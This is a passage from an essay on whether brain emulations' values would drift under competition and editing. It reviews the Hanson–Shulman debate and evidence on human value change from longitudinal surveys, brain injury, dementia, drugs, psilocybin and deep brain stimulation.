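### Hanson's objections

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson (2011) objects that shared values are harder to maintain and less useful than Shulman supposes. He suspects that Shulman pictures values as a small file that any number of minds could easily store, whereas values in a real mind may be mixed up with everything else. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take considerable resources.

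One skeptic points out that, in nature and business, larger groups tend to share values less fully. Parts of one brain share values more fully than members of a family or a species do, and a team shares them more fully than a nation. If sharing values gave such large advantages, one might expect large groups to do more of it. Critics reply that future minds would exchange information quickly and easily, so their parts would have less reason to evolve separately. This exchange would make differences easier to find, but someone would still have to decide which ones to remove.

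Hanson also thinks that relying on brief copies of one central emulation would hold back innovation. Copies who specialised in different jobs would learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind. The emulation who is best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist in it. Genetic and cultural evolution have already adapted people to loyal teams, so increasing loyalty further might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

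His main alternative is ordinary contracts. An emulation could agree before being copied that the copy would begin with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Farmers lived under similar terms for centuries, starving if their land did not produce enough, without needing devotion to a superorganism. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect themselves from theft and enslavement by other lineages. A commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* adds that sharing a value isn't enough, because a million copies who all put the individual first would still refuse to sacrifice themselves.

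The two men disagree less about small groups than about large ones. Hanson accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would coordinate somewhat more easily. In his later book he goes further and predicts that emulations will trust their clans, the sets of copies of one original human, more than people now trust their families or identical twins. He also expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, at a half or a third of the usual cost. He sees no reason why any of this would produce a single group whose values are shared across a civilisation.

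Hanson's alternative offers less reassurance about value stability than it seems to, because contracts could replace superorganisms but lineages would still compete. If he is right that large-scale coordination is hard, lineages will also find it hard to agree not to use risky edits.

### Faster change and stronger selection

In his later essay *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson asks whether digital minds would suffer from the kind of drift he sees in human cultures. He sees no reason for their natural rate of drift to be very different if they inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for people who campaign for new norms. But everything would happen faster, so a society whose economy doubled every few months could go through centuries of cultural change in a few years, even if its norms changed no more per doubling than ours do.

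Selection on the cultures of digital minds would probably be much stronger than it is on cultures today. If regulation let wages fall to subsistence, a culture with costly norms could succumb to poverty, disease or war, as cultures did several centuries ago. The effect on cultural variety is harder to predict. Cheap travel and communication would push digital minds towards a single world culture, but groups might handle the change from biological to digital life differently.

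Hanson regards stronger selection as a possible cure for social decline because it would remove the norms that cause it, while Bostrom fears the same process. They can agree on most of the mechanism because "adaptive" means only that a culture survives and grows. People who want their descendants to flourish, whatever those descendants come to value, have reason to side with Hanson, but anyone who wants particular things to last, such as art or kindness to strangers, has more reason to worry.

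*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* also warns against strict human control. Digital minds who were effectively enslaved might be unable to form cultures with their own norms, so the existing drift would continue until they revolted. Hanson would let them change their values roughly as humans would have, even if the same changes happened sooner. This comparison with humans weakens once editing is common, because the forecast of ordinary drift assumes that digital minds inherit our reluctance to change, and an edit could reduce that reluctance directly.

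### Which premises carry the conclusion

The takeover is fast because copying is cheap. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, makes the same case about intelligent software in general, so the argument depends little on the details of human brains. If every emulation could veto being copied, or if hardware were scarce, a productive lineage might earn high wages without replacing anybody. Edits could still spread between existing people if they worked in more than one brain. People would then feel pressure to accept them, much as athletes feel pressure to take drugs, but those who refused would lose their careers rather than stop existing.

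Emulations that refuse editing might not earn enough to survive if wages are close to subsistence. Hanson predicts that almost all wages will fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 humans have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks exist. At four times that cost, an unedited worker who produced half as much as her edited rivals would still earn twice what she needed, but at 1.05 times, a 5 per cent disadvantage would put her below subsistence. Emulations with savings or other property could also survive without competitive wages, though they might become a shrinking minority. If wages stayed well above subsistence, selection could therefore change the typical mind without eliminating the others.

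The argument also depends on somebody being able to find useful edits. If nobody could, selection could only act on existing kinds of people. Hanson expects the winners to be smart, conscientious, agreeable and often religious, and to work perhaps 12 hours a day. Such a population would on average have different priorities from ours, but everyone in it would be recognisably human.

The argument also requires that useful edits tend to change values, or at least do so more often than equally productive alternatives. Shulman states this as a condition and offers no evidence of how often it would hold. If safe edits raised output just as much, competition would give nobody a reason to prefer the risky ones. But lineages would still need to know which edits were safe, and a market that rewards only output would not pay them to find out. The effects of even a weak connection between output and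 some value could then add up over many rounds of selection.

As a forecast, weak regulation is the least secure premise. Hanson told io9 that he assumes low regulation partly because such scenarios are easier to analyse, and that many jurisdictions would eventually regulate many things. A country that banned risky edits could protect its own emulations as long as it could enforce the ban and survive its rivals' growth. Hanson and Shulman both doubt that this protection would last, because the places with the fewest restrictions could soon dominate the rest. If the economy doubled in weeks, a government might have only months to notice that it was falling behind. The competitive pressure to allow risky edits would remain unless the rules covered all the serious competitors.

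That conclusion assumes that a ban on risky edits makes a country less competitive. Hanson thinks the most likely regulations are those that bring a competitive advantage, and such a ban might be one of them. Banks and hospitals could prefer workers from a country that guaranteed the workers' values had not changed, and pay more for them, but only if they could check the guarantee.

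## How values change in ordinary human lives

People's values change even without editing, so a guarantee that an emulated worker's values had not changed would need a baseline for comparison. People who worry about editing often assume that this ordinary change is slow and roughly predictable. Surveys that follow the same people for many years provide better evidence that it is slow than that it is predictable. These surveys also cover only a few decades, while a fast emulation could experience centuries of life in one calendar year.

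### How psychologists measure values

Psychologists mostly find out what people value by asking them. Shalom Schwartz, whose ten types of value Feygin and colleagues apply to emulations, developed two questionnaires for this. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes both. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 value terms from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire works better for children and others who find abstract terms difficult. It describes imaginary people, such as a woman who wants others to recognise her achievements, and respondents say how similar each person is to them.

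Schwartz arranges the ten types in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Benevolence and universalism (self-transcendence) lie opposite power and achievement (self-enhancement). Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) lie opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation, in the sense of keeping things as they are).

Researchers often score each value relative to the person's average rating for all of them. This corrects for people who call everything important, but if an edit made an emulated person care less about everything by the same amount, the relative scores would not change.

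In this research, "stable" can mean that people keep their rank relative to one another or that the group's average stays the same. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the first scores don't help predict the second. If everybody in a town became more attached to tradition by the same amount, rank-order stability would be perfect even though everyone had changed. The average might also stay the same while individuals change, for example if half the town became more attached to tradition and half less.

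A correlation between earlier and later scores is easier to judge when converted to an amount of change. If the spread of scores stays the same, a correlation of r means that individual changes have a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)) times the standard deviation (SD) of scores across people. A correlation of 0.98 means typical changes of about 0.2 SD, and a correlation of 0.5 means changes of about 1 SD. At a correlation of 0, a person's score is no closer to her own earlier score than to that of a randomly chosen stranger.

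### What happens over years and decades

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) tracked the values of 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys over 12 years. The rank-order correlation for these values averaged 0.53 between one survey and the next, and 0.44 between the first and the last.

Most of the gap between a correlation of 0.53 after a year or two and a perfect correlation of 1 must be noise in the answers. The correlations averaged 0.54 for surveys a year apart, just under 0.53 for surveys three years apart and 0.44 after 12 years. If people's values changed enough in one year to bring the correlation down to 0.54, three years should have brought it much lower. The figures fit well if noise multiplies every correlation by about 0.55 and the underlying values correlate at about 0.98 from one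 year to the next. *The hierarchy of consistency revisited* (2019), a post on the psychology blog Replication Index, gives the same yearly figure, 0.98, as an older estimate for personality traits by the psychologist Conley.

Other panels have produced higher raw correlations than the Dutch one. For *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals. The correlations averaged 0.69 for the first interval and 0.77 for the second. Young adults usually change more than older ones, so the higher correlations are most likely due to a less noisy questionnaire. For *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016) tracked 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and also found high stability, except that among women the stability of conservation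 values peaked at age 50 and then declined.

A group's average values also change slowly. Smallenbroek and colleagues analysed surveys of 242 German peace activists and sympathisers, taken between 1999, when the participants were about 28, and 2017. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16, or nearly 0.4 SD in 18 years. Self-transcendence rose by about 0.2 points and self-enhancement fell by about the same amount. A sample of 19,566 people from the general German population, surveyed over 26 years with a different questionnaire, showed the same three trends. In the Dutch panel, most of the change was in the youngest generation, who came to care more about security and self-direction and less about power and stimulation. The oldest generation's averages did not change.

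*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* counts only a handful of studies that have followed adults' values over time, mostly for three years or less. Research on personality traits, the characteristic ways people feel and behave, goes back further and covers far more people. Traits are only a substitute for values, because a conscientious person can pursue almost any value conscientiously. *Personality Stability and Change* (2022), a meta-analysis, combined results on rank-order stability from 189 samples with 178,503 people. Stability rose through childhood and adolescence and leveled off in young adulthood, with little sign of a further rise after 25. These results give some support to Hanson's expectation that emulations will grow less flexible with experience, but little of that support comes from life after 25.

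### How much of the change was foreseeable

When one of a person's values changes, related values tend to change too. *The structure of intraindividual value change* reports four studies, in different countries and with different questionnaires, in which an increase in one value came with slight increases in compatible values and decreases in opposed ones. Vecchione and colleagues found the same pattern, which fits a model that arranges values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and opposed values on opposite sides. Relative scoring explains some of this, because if one score rises the others must on average fall, but it does not explain why the falls are concentrated among opposed values. If a person had become more attached to power, one could reasonably guess that she had become less benevolent.

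This has limited use for forecasting because the forecaster needs to know which value will change first. About 45 per cent of the variation in the activists' answers was between the same person's answers at different times. Steady personal trends, up or down, explained 3 to 5.5 per cent of the total variation, depending on the value. The rest of the 45 per cent was noise or nonlinear change. Age therefore predicts the average values of a large group fairly well but is a poor guide to any one member's.

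Extrapolating from a short study can also give the wrong curve. Milfont and colleagues extrapolated from three years of New Zealand data to the whole of adulthood, and their curve for openness to change declined steadily. Among the German activists, openness to change fell during their thirties but returned to its starting level by their mid-forties. It declined overall in the general German sample, so the New Zealand curve may suit ordinary people better than activists, and the first people to be emulated are unlikely to be ordinary.

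Life events account for some of the change in values that age does not. Researchers have looked for changes after migration, parenthood, an earthquake and a terrorist attack, but Leijen and colleagues class these as studies with two measurements, which can show that migrants' values differ after the move but not whether those values later change back. The evidence on personality is a little firmer. A review discussed in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) found that people became more extraverted and less neurotic after starting their first romantic relationship, and more agreeable and conscientious after leaving school for college or work. Damian and colleagues caution that such effects may be modest and that the evidence is preliminary.

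The same event can also affect people's values differently. One study in Smallenbroek and colleagues' survey of the literature measured the values of English police trainees before their training and again nine months later. Trainees who already held particular values strongly were more likely to develop them further than those who held opposing ones. The training was intended to shape the trainees, but its effect depended on the values they already held. Psychologists have also changed people's values in laboratory experiments, but only over short periods, so it is unclear whether the changes would last once people returned to ordinary life.

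Experience may tend to strengthen the values a person already has, partly because people choose many of their experiences. If so, ordinary learning protects those values somewhat, and a direct edit would bypass that protection.

### Sudden changes

Religious conversion is the best-known exception to gradual change. Some converts say that what mattered most to them changed within a day, and people without religious beliefs describe similar transformations after a bereavement or a narrow escape from death. These accounts are often detailed and sincere, but they are weak evidence about how often values change suddenly or how long the change lasts. Nobody knows beforehand who will convert, so researchers have rarely measured a convert's values in the week before. Converts may also remember their old selves as worse than they were, and people whose transformation wore off in a month are less likely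 to report it.

A large panel should catch a few such cases by chance. Leijen and colleagues compared each person's ranking of nine values in 2008 with their ranking in 2020. The average correlation was 0.61, but for a quarter of people it was below 0.47, and the lowest was −0.97, an almost complete reversal. That person may have been a convert, but someone who misread the scale in one of the surveys would produce the same result. The surveys were also one to three years apart, so an overnight change looks the same as one that took two years.

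So the panels do not show that sudden shifts are rare enough to ignore. If one person in 200 had gone through a lasting transformation during the Dutch study, that would be eight out of 1,599, too few to change the averages much. An emulation with the same risk every 12 years would have about a one in three chance of at least one such transformation in 1,000 years. A value shift in an edited emulation could then have a natural cause, and its operators would need unedited copies to tell whether the edit was responsible.

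### A thousand years in one

Hanson's typical office emulation, running at a thousand times human speed, would live 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year. It would live through the 12 years of the Dutch panel in just over four days. Damian and colleagues compared the personalities of 1,795 Americans in adolescence and 50 years later, an interval the emulation would live through in 18 days. A human lifetime of 100 years would take it about five weeks, so no study of people could cover most of its first year.

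The average trends cannot be extrapolated far. If the activists' attachment to conservation kept rising at the same rate, it would reach the top of the scale after about 122 years, or six and a half weeks for the emulation. The trend would have to flatten or reverse before then, and we cannot tell when from 18 years of data.

Rank-order correlations have a similar but less obvious problem. In *Patterns of Continuity*, Fraley and Roberts (2005) drew two curves that fitted correlations averaging about 0.65 for adult personality traits. One fell towards zero as the interval between measurements grew, and the other levelled off at about 0.55. The first implies that personality eventually loses all connection with its starting point, and the second implies that some of it lasts indefinitely.

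The same calculation works for values, using the yearly stability of 0.98 that fits the Dutch data. In the first case, the correlation falls by 2 per cent each year, so after t years it is 0.98^t. In the second case, half of the variation between people comes from something that never changes and the other half fades at a constant rate, so the correlation is 0.5 + 0.5 × b^t. Setting b at about 0.954 makes the two cases agree at 12 years. Both columns leave out the noise in the questionnaires.

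| Subjective years | Time at 1,000 times human speed | Correlation if it keeps decaying | Correlation if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 hours | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 day | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 4 days | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 18 days | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1 year | 0.00 | 0.50 |

During the first 12 years, the correlations in the two cases never differ by more than about 0.01, and noise in the questionnaires would shrink that difference further. Researchers could not tell the cases apart with a panel the size of the Dutch one, which has a sampling error of nearly 0.02 on each correlation. After 1,000 years, the emulation in the first case would resemble the person it came from no more than a stranger does. In the second case it would still resemble that person, although a typical value would have moved by a full SD.

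The figure of one half is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true share for values. *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) attributes 83 per cent of the reliable variation in personality between people to influences that stay constant, but only about half for self-esteem, life satisfaction and mood. Values could resemble either group. The noise-corrected Dutch correlations had already fallen to about 0.8 after 12 years, which suggests that the fixed share is somewhat smaller for values than for personality traits.

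The longest studies do not settle whether stability levels off. Damian and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.31 over 50 years after correcting for measurement error, and 0.23 before. A correlation multiplied by 0.977 each year would also reach 0.31 after 50 years. But Fraley and Roberts's model, in which stability levels off, had led people to expect about 0.20 before correction, which is close to the observed 0.23. Fraley and Roberts had pointed out that such a result would be ambiguous because nobody can work out where a curve is heading from measurements at only two times, however far apart.

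A still longer study, *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years*, found correlations near zero. Stability may keep declining over longer intervals, but correlations this weak could easily result from how the study measured personality. It had about 170 participants. Teachers rated them as children on six single items, while as adults they rated themselves or were rated by people close to them.

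The best evidence for levelling off comes from combining correlations measured over many intervals. Fraley and Roberts assembled 3,218 correlations from 124 samples and looked closely at neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and upset. Correlations between neuroticism at age one and later ages fell quickly at first, then settled at around 0.2 to 0.3. A model that included a constant influence on each person fitted these data better than one that didn't. Their table stops at age 30 because there were too few data beyond it, so the case for a permanent plateau rests mainly on the years when people are growing up.

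Small errors in estimates of yearly stability also matter more as time passes. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) estimates a yearly stability of 0.96 from a set of small early studies, while an earlier post on the same blog reports figures above 0.99 from a different dataset. If stability keeps decaying at the same rate, 0.96 a year leaves a correlation of 0.02 after a century, and 0.99 leaves 0.37.

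Both curves may be too reassuring because they assume that the overall spread of values stays as it is among people now. Under that assumption, even complete decay would only turn the emulation into some other kind of ordinary person. Humans don't live long enough for anyone to test this. Over centuries, values might spread well beyond the range found in any human population, as they do in the drift model when nothing pulls them back.

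It is also unclear how much of the drift would speed up with the emulation. Leijen and colleagues list three sources of adult value change that Schwartz proposed: events in society such as wars and economic crises, physical decline, and personal events such as marriage or retirement. An emulation might not decline physically unless its makers modelled ageing. If it worked alone at a thousand times human speed, a four-year war would last 4,000 subjective years, and it might go subjective centuries without making a new friend. If it lived among others running at the same speed, it would have as many friendships, quarrels and careers per subjective year as a human has. An emulation could therefore drift much more slowly or much faster than its clock speed suggests, depending on its company.

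In Fraley and Roberts's model, stability levels off because a constant factor keeps drawing a person back to the same region. In humans, this factor could be genes, or surroundings that stay the same for life. The nearest equivalent in an emulation would be the parts of the software that experience can't alter, together with the world its operators keep it in. Operators could change either, and then even an accurate long-term forecast for the unedited mind would no longer apply to the edited one.

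## How drugs, implants and brain damage change values

Medical treatments, injuries and diseases are the nearest human equivalents of software edits to an emulated mind, because they change the brain directly. A drug resembles an edit to a global setting. An electrode implanted deep in the brain resembles a local edit that an operator can adjust or switch off. A stroke, tumour or dementia resembles deleting cells and connections, usually far more than an editor would choose.

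Hardly any of these interventions are meant to change values. Surgeons implant electrodes to stop tremors, and doctors prescribe drugs for stiffness or depression, so a change in what the patient cares about is a side effect. The medical evidence is therefore mostly about how values change when someone alters a brain for another reason, and it is a poorer guide to edits intended to change them.

### Damage and moral judgement

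People who injure the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, as adults usually keep their intelligence and can still state the rules of decent behaviour, but they feel much less compassion, shame and guilt. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 written scenarios to six such patients, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people. Some scenarios involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. Others were "personal", such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. If emotion helps produce moral judgements, the six patients should approve of personal harm more often than the other participants but judge the remaining scenarios normally.

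The results matched this prediction. On the 13 personal dilemmas that divided opinion, the odds that a patient approved of the harmful act were 4.7 times the odds for a healthy person. If healthy people approved of an act half the time, the patients would approve about 82 per cent of the time. But like everyone else, the patients rejected acts that had little justification, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

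Poor self-control is unlikely to explain the patients' answers. They were responding to imaginary cases, with nothing to tempt them, and five of the six scored normally on a test of inhibition. They seem to have weighed harm differently, which is close to a change in values. The sample is small, and nobody had given the patients the scenarios before their injuries. However, *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists about ten studies with similar results in patients with frontal damage or dementia.

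Someone who predicted that these patients would be less emotional in general would have been wrong about how they play the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people do, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. The same injury apparently left people with weaker feelings about harm to others and stronger reactions to slights against themselves. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the game has real consequences and the dilemmas have none, so the dilemmas may not show what the patients would actually do.

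Damage to closely connected brain regions can shift moral judgments in opposite directions. The hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, has strong links with the ventromedial cortex. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients with hippocampal damage. The patients approved of sacrificing one person to save several less often than healthy people did, which is the opposite of the effect of ventromedial damage. An editor who assumed that closely connected regions have similar effects would have predicted the wrong change.

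### Changed values or lost self-control

People who start behaving badly after a brain injury have not necessarily changed their values. They may disapprove of what they are doing and be unable to stop.

In 2003 the neurologists Burns and Swerdlow described a 40-year-old schoolteacher in Virginia who had begun collecting child pornography and had made sexual advances to his stepdaughter. He had a tumour in the right orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye. His urges disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour, came back when it regrew and disappeared again after a second operation. This is strong evidence that the tumour caused the behaviour, but not that it changed his values. He knew his behaviour was wrong. He also propositioned hospital staff, which suggests a general loss of restraint. Patients with similar histories often steal, overeat or lose their tempers.

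The case also doesn't show how often tumours do this. Patrick Kelly, then head of neurosurgery at New York University Medical Center, told CBS News that he had never seen a tumour turn anyone into a paedophile, though he had seen tumours make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic. Journals publish cases because they are striking, so a patient whose tumour left his priorities unchanged would not have been worth writing up.

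In lesion-network studies of such cases, researchers mark each patient's injury on a map of how brain regions normally work together, then look for a network the injuries share. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* reports that the injuries of patients like the schoolteacher were scattered across the brain, but 95 per cent belonged to a single network.

That figure is of limited use to an editor, because the researchers started with people who had the behaviour and worked back to the injury. An editor needs to know how likely the behaviour is, given the injury. Suppose that 19 of 20 such patients had damage in the network, but so did 10,000 people who never behaved this way. The chance that damage there leads to the behaviour would then be about 0.2 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The samples are also small. *The origins of evil*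 (Dugré and Potvin, 2022) draws on the injuries of only 17 people who became antisocial.

Even among people who become aggressive after a brain injury, the affected network does not determine what they will do. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) groups 47 such patients whose injuries affected a network around the ventromedial cortex. Criminal behaviour was recorded for 25 of them but not for the other 22.

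Studies of dementia have larger samples. The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia damages the front of the brain early and often changes a person's conduct before it affects memory. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people with various dementias and related diseases. On average, 53 per cent of patients with the behavioural variant had done something they counted as criminal, compared with 12 per cent of those with Alzheimer's disease and 6 per cent of those with Parkinson's and similar conditions. The reviewers had predicted that frontotemporal dementia would have the highest rate. However, they counted acts ranging from urinating in public to homicide, and only 339 of the patients had the behavioural variant.

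Misdiagnosis probably doesn't explain the gap. *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease* also found more criminal behaviour in the frontotemporal group, among 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses pathologists had confirmed from brain tissue. A 2025 review, *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*, gives the rates as 42 per cent for frontotemporal dementia and 15 per cent for Alzheimer's. General confusion is also unlikely to explain the difference, since Alzheimer's patients become confused too.

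It is hard to tell whether patients with frontotemporal dementia stop caring about others or stop being able to restrain themselves. Many lose both empathy and self-control, and a theft could result from either loss. Schroeter and colleagues found that offending eventually drops below the rate in the general population, but this doesn't answer the question or show that patients' old values have returned, because by then many are probably too disabled to commit crimes.

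### Living with half a brain

Some people lose far more tissue than the schoolteacher did and still function well. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy. *Hemihydranencephaly* cites a series of 71 children who had this surgery at an average age of about seven and whose cognitive performance changed little. Adults can also recover. *Case Report* (Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues, 2022) describes a middle-aged man who was functioning well six years after such an operation, which followed a massive stroke.

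These cases support the critics who told Hanson that brains are resilient, but they mostly concern thinking, not priorities. A seven-year-old has few settled values to compare with later ones, and a child with severe epilepsy may already have been relying on the healthy hemisphere. *Reorganization of the Social Brain* is more relevant because it describes four people with one hemisphere whose general cognition was strikingly intact but whose ability to process social and emotional information varied. An edit to an emulated mind might likewise change its values while leaving its competence intact.

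Recovery also takes time. In Fisher and colleagues' patient, the networks of the remaining hemisphere had become more closely connected with one another than in healthy people. An emulation could reorganise itself like this only if its makers had modelled plasticity well and it ran for long enough. Operators who tested it an hour after an edit might see damage that would later heal, or miss changes that come with the healing.

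### Drugs that change choices

Researchers can randomly assign people to take a drug, which they cannot do with brain damage. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) reports two such drug experiments on healthy volunteers. In one, 89 people took either a placebo or citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the effect of serotonin. In the other, 86 took either a placebo or levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. The volunteers then made 172 choices that traded money for themselves against mildly painful electric shocks, either to themselves or to an anonymous stranger. A computer picked one choice to carry out for real.

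The team summarised each person's choices with a number κ (kappa), between 0 and 1, for how much pain counts against money. If an option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its value, leaving out an adjustment for loss aversion, is

(1 − κ)Δm − κΔs.

The person is indifferent when this equals zero, which happens at a price of κ/(1 − κ) per shock. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. As κ approaches 1, the price rises without limit. Each person had one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's.

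On the placebo, people wanted 44p for each shock to the stranger and 35p for each shock to themselves. On citalopram, they wanted 73p and 60p. The researchers had predicted a rise because earlier work linked serotonin to the avoidance of unpleasant outcomes. The effect was larger in people who received a higher dose for their body weight, and changes in pain thresholds or less impulsive button-pressing did not explain it. No other drug study described here gives better evidence that altering brain chemistry can change how people weigh harm.

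Levodopa had a weaker effect, also in the predicted direction. It removed most of the extra weight that people usually give to a stranger's pain, and those who took it delivered about ten more shocks to the stranger over the experiment. This result was only just statistically significant.

In the 2015 experiment, citalopram increased the money people would give up to spare a stranger pain by about 66 per cent and to spare themselves pain by about 71 per cent, so it did not make them kinder in particular. An operator who used a digital version of the drug to make an emulation gentler would probably make her more cautious on her own behalf too. *Normal Human Variation* describes an earlier experiment in which people on citalopram were less willing to endorse killing one person to save several, and objections to that finding from the philosopher John Harris, who doubts that drugs can improve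 moral decisions. The direction of the change was foreseeable, but whether it was an improvement depends on one's ethics. The 2015 experiment also tested people only while a single dose was at its peak, so it could not show that any lasting priority had changed.

Dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine in the brain, relieve the stiffness and slowness of Parkinson's disease, but some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. The DOMINION study, a survey of 3,090 North American patients, found such impulse-control disorders in 17.1 per cent of those on agonists and 6.9 per cent of the rest. *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found similar rates among 470 patients in Luxembourg, 15.4 per cent with agonists and 6.9 per cent without. In a Spanish study of 613 patients, *Non-motor symptom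 burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, the risk rose with the dose.

Doctors chose which drug each patient got in these surveys, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the patients. Taken at face value, the Luxembourg figures mean about one extra case for every 12 people who take an agonist. A doctor can therefore predict that the disorders will become more common in a large group, but any one patient will probably not develop one. Knowing the patient improves the prediction a little, since the Spanish patients with these disorders were more likely to have had similar problems before. Marín-Lahoz, Pagonabarraga and colleagues (2018), in *Parkinson's Disease*, conclude that an impulsive temperament makes the disorders more severe but does not cause them.

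Reported rates also depend heavily on where and how researchers look. Wang, Wei and Xiao (2016), in *A survey of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease patients*, interviewed 217 patients in Shanghai and confirmed a disorder in about 4 per cent. *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found at least one impulsive behaviour in about 45 per cent of patients, but it counted excessive absorption in hobbies. Estimates of how often the digital equivalent of an agonist causes trouble could vary as widely for the same reasons.

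Compulsive gambling in people taking dopamine agonists looks more like lost control than changed values, since many of them hate what they are doing. But the drug seems to strengthen a desire, and a person who acts on a strong desire for years may come to approve of it. In a Luxembourg study, impulse control disorders became more frequent among agonist users over two years. An operator who tested an edit with the same effect on a copy of an emulated mind for a week would miss some of the harm.

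### Psilocybin and reported values

People often say that one dose of psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, changed their outlook for months. In an early study of 52 healthy people, summarised in *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans*, personality tests showed that openness to experience had risen one to two months after psilocybin and was still higher after 14 months.

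Later trials have given that finding little support. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, analysed a trial in which 89 healthy volunteers took 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. None of the five main personality traits, including openness, differed reliably between the groups after 8 or 85 days. *Moderating factors in psilocybin-assisted treatment affecting mood and personality*, a 2025 study with no control group, found that openness rose at first in people receiving psilocybin with therapy, but did not find that the rise lasted.

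In the 2026 trial, the volunteers also rated how much 50 of their attitudes had changed since the session, from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased). These are the average ratings after 85 days:

| Reported change | Placebo | 10 mg | 25 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 items | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Self-acceptance | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Concern for others | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Spirituality | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
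| Concern with worldly achievement | 0.01 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Religiousness | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.00 |

Anyone who had read the earlier psychedelic studies could have predicted the direction of most of these changes, and so could many of the volunteers. Over a third of them had used psilocybin before, and its effects are so obvious that those who received it almost certainly knew they had not taken a placebo. The larger dose had no greater effect than the smaller one, which would be expected if the volunteers' belief that they had taken a psychedelic caused much of the change, though 10 mg may also be enough for the full effect.

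Volunteers in the trial who took psilocybin said they had become more concerned for others. But all the volunteers had filled in questionnaires on empathy and social responsibility before and after the session, and the groups did not differ on either. The questionnaires may have missed a real change, but I would trust them more than a person's memory of how much they used to care. An emulation asked after an edit whether its values had changed would also be relying on its memory of what it used to value.

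*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* (Weiss, Ginige and colleagues, 2023) compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a close chemical relative of citalopram, in depressed patients. After six weeks, patients in both groups were less neurotic, less disagreeable and less impulsive, and more open. Some of the changes were larger with psilocybin, but a 2025 review, *Catalyst for change*, reports no significant difference between the treatments. Two quite different drugs may have had similar effects because both relieved depression, and people answer personality questions differently when they are no longer depressed.

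Psilocybin is also only partly like an edit. In the 2026 trial, volunteers who felt more bliss and unity during the session tended to report larger changes in their values. If those feelings caused the changes, the drug worked partly through experience. Copying its chemical effects into an emulation without that experience might not produce the same changes.

### Personality after deep brain stimulation

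In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a device that delivers electrical pulses. The treatment often relieves the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. Some early reports described patients who no longer felt like themselves or who seemed like different people to their families, and ethicists based a large literature on these reports.

The reports had serious weaknesses. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* that most relied on case histories or interviews after the operation, and many ignored the effects of the disease and its drugs. Some patients had trouble at home or at work because their families had to adjust to their recovery. Researchers also don't agree on what to measure, because personality has no single accepted definition,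 as the 2025 review *Deep Brain Stimulation* notes.

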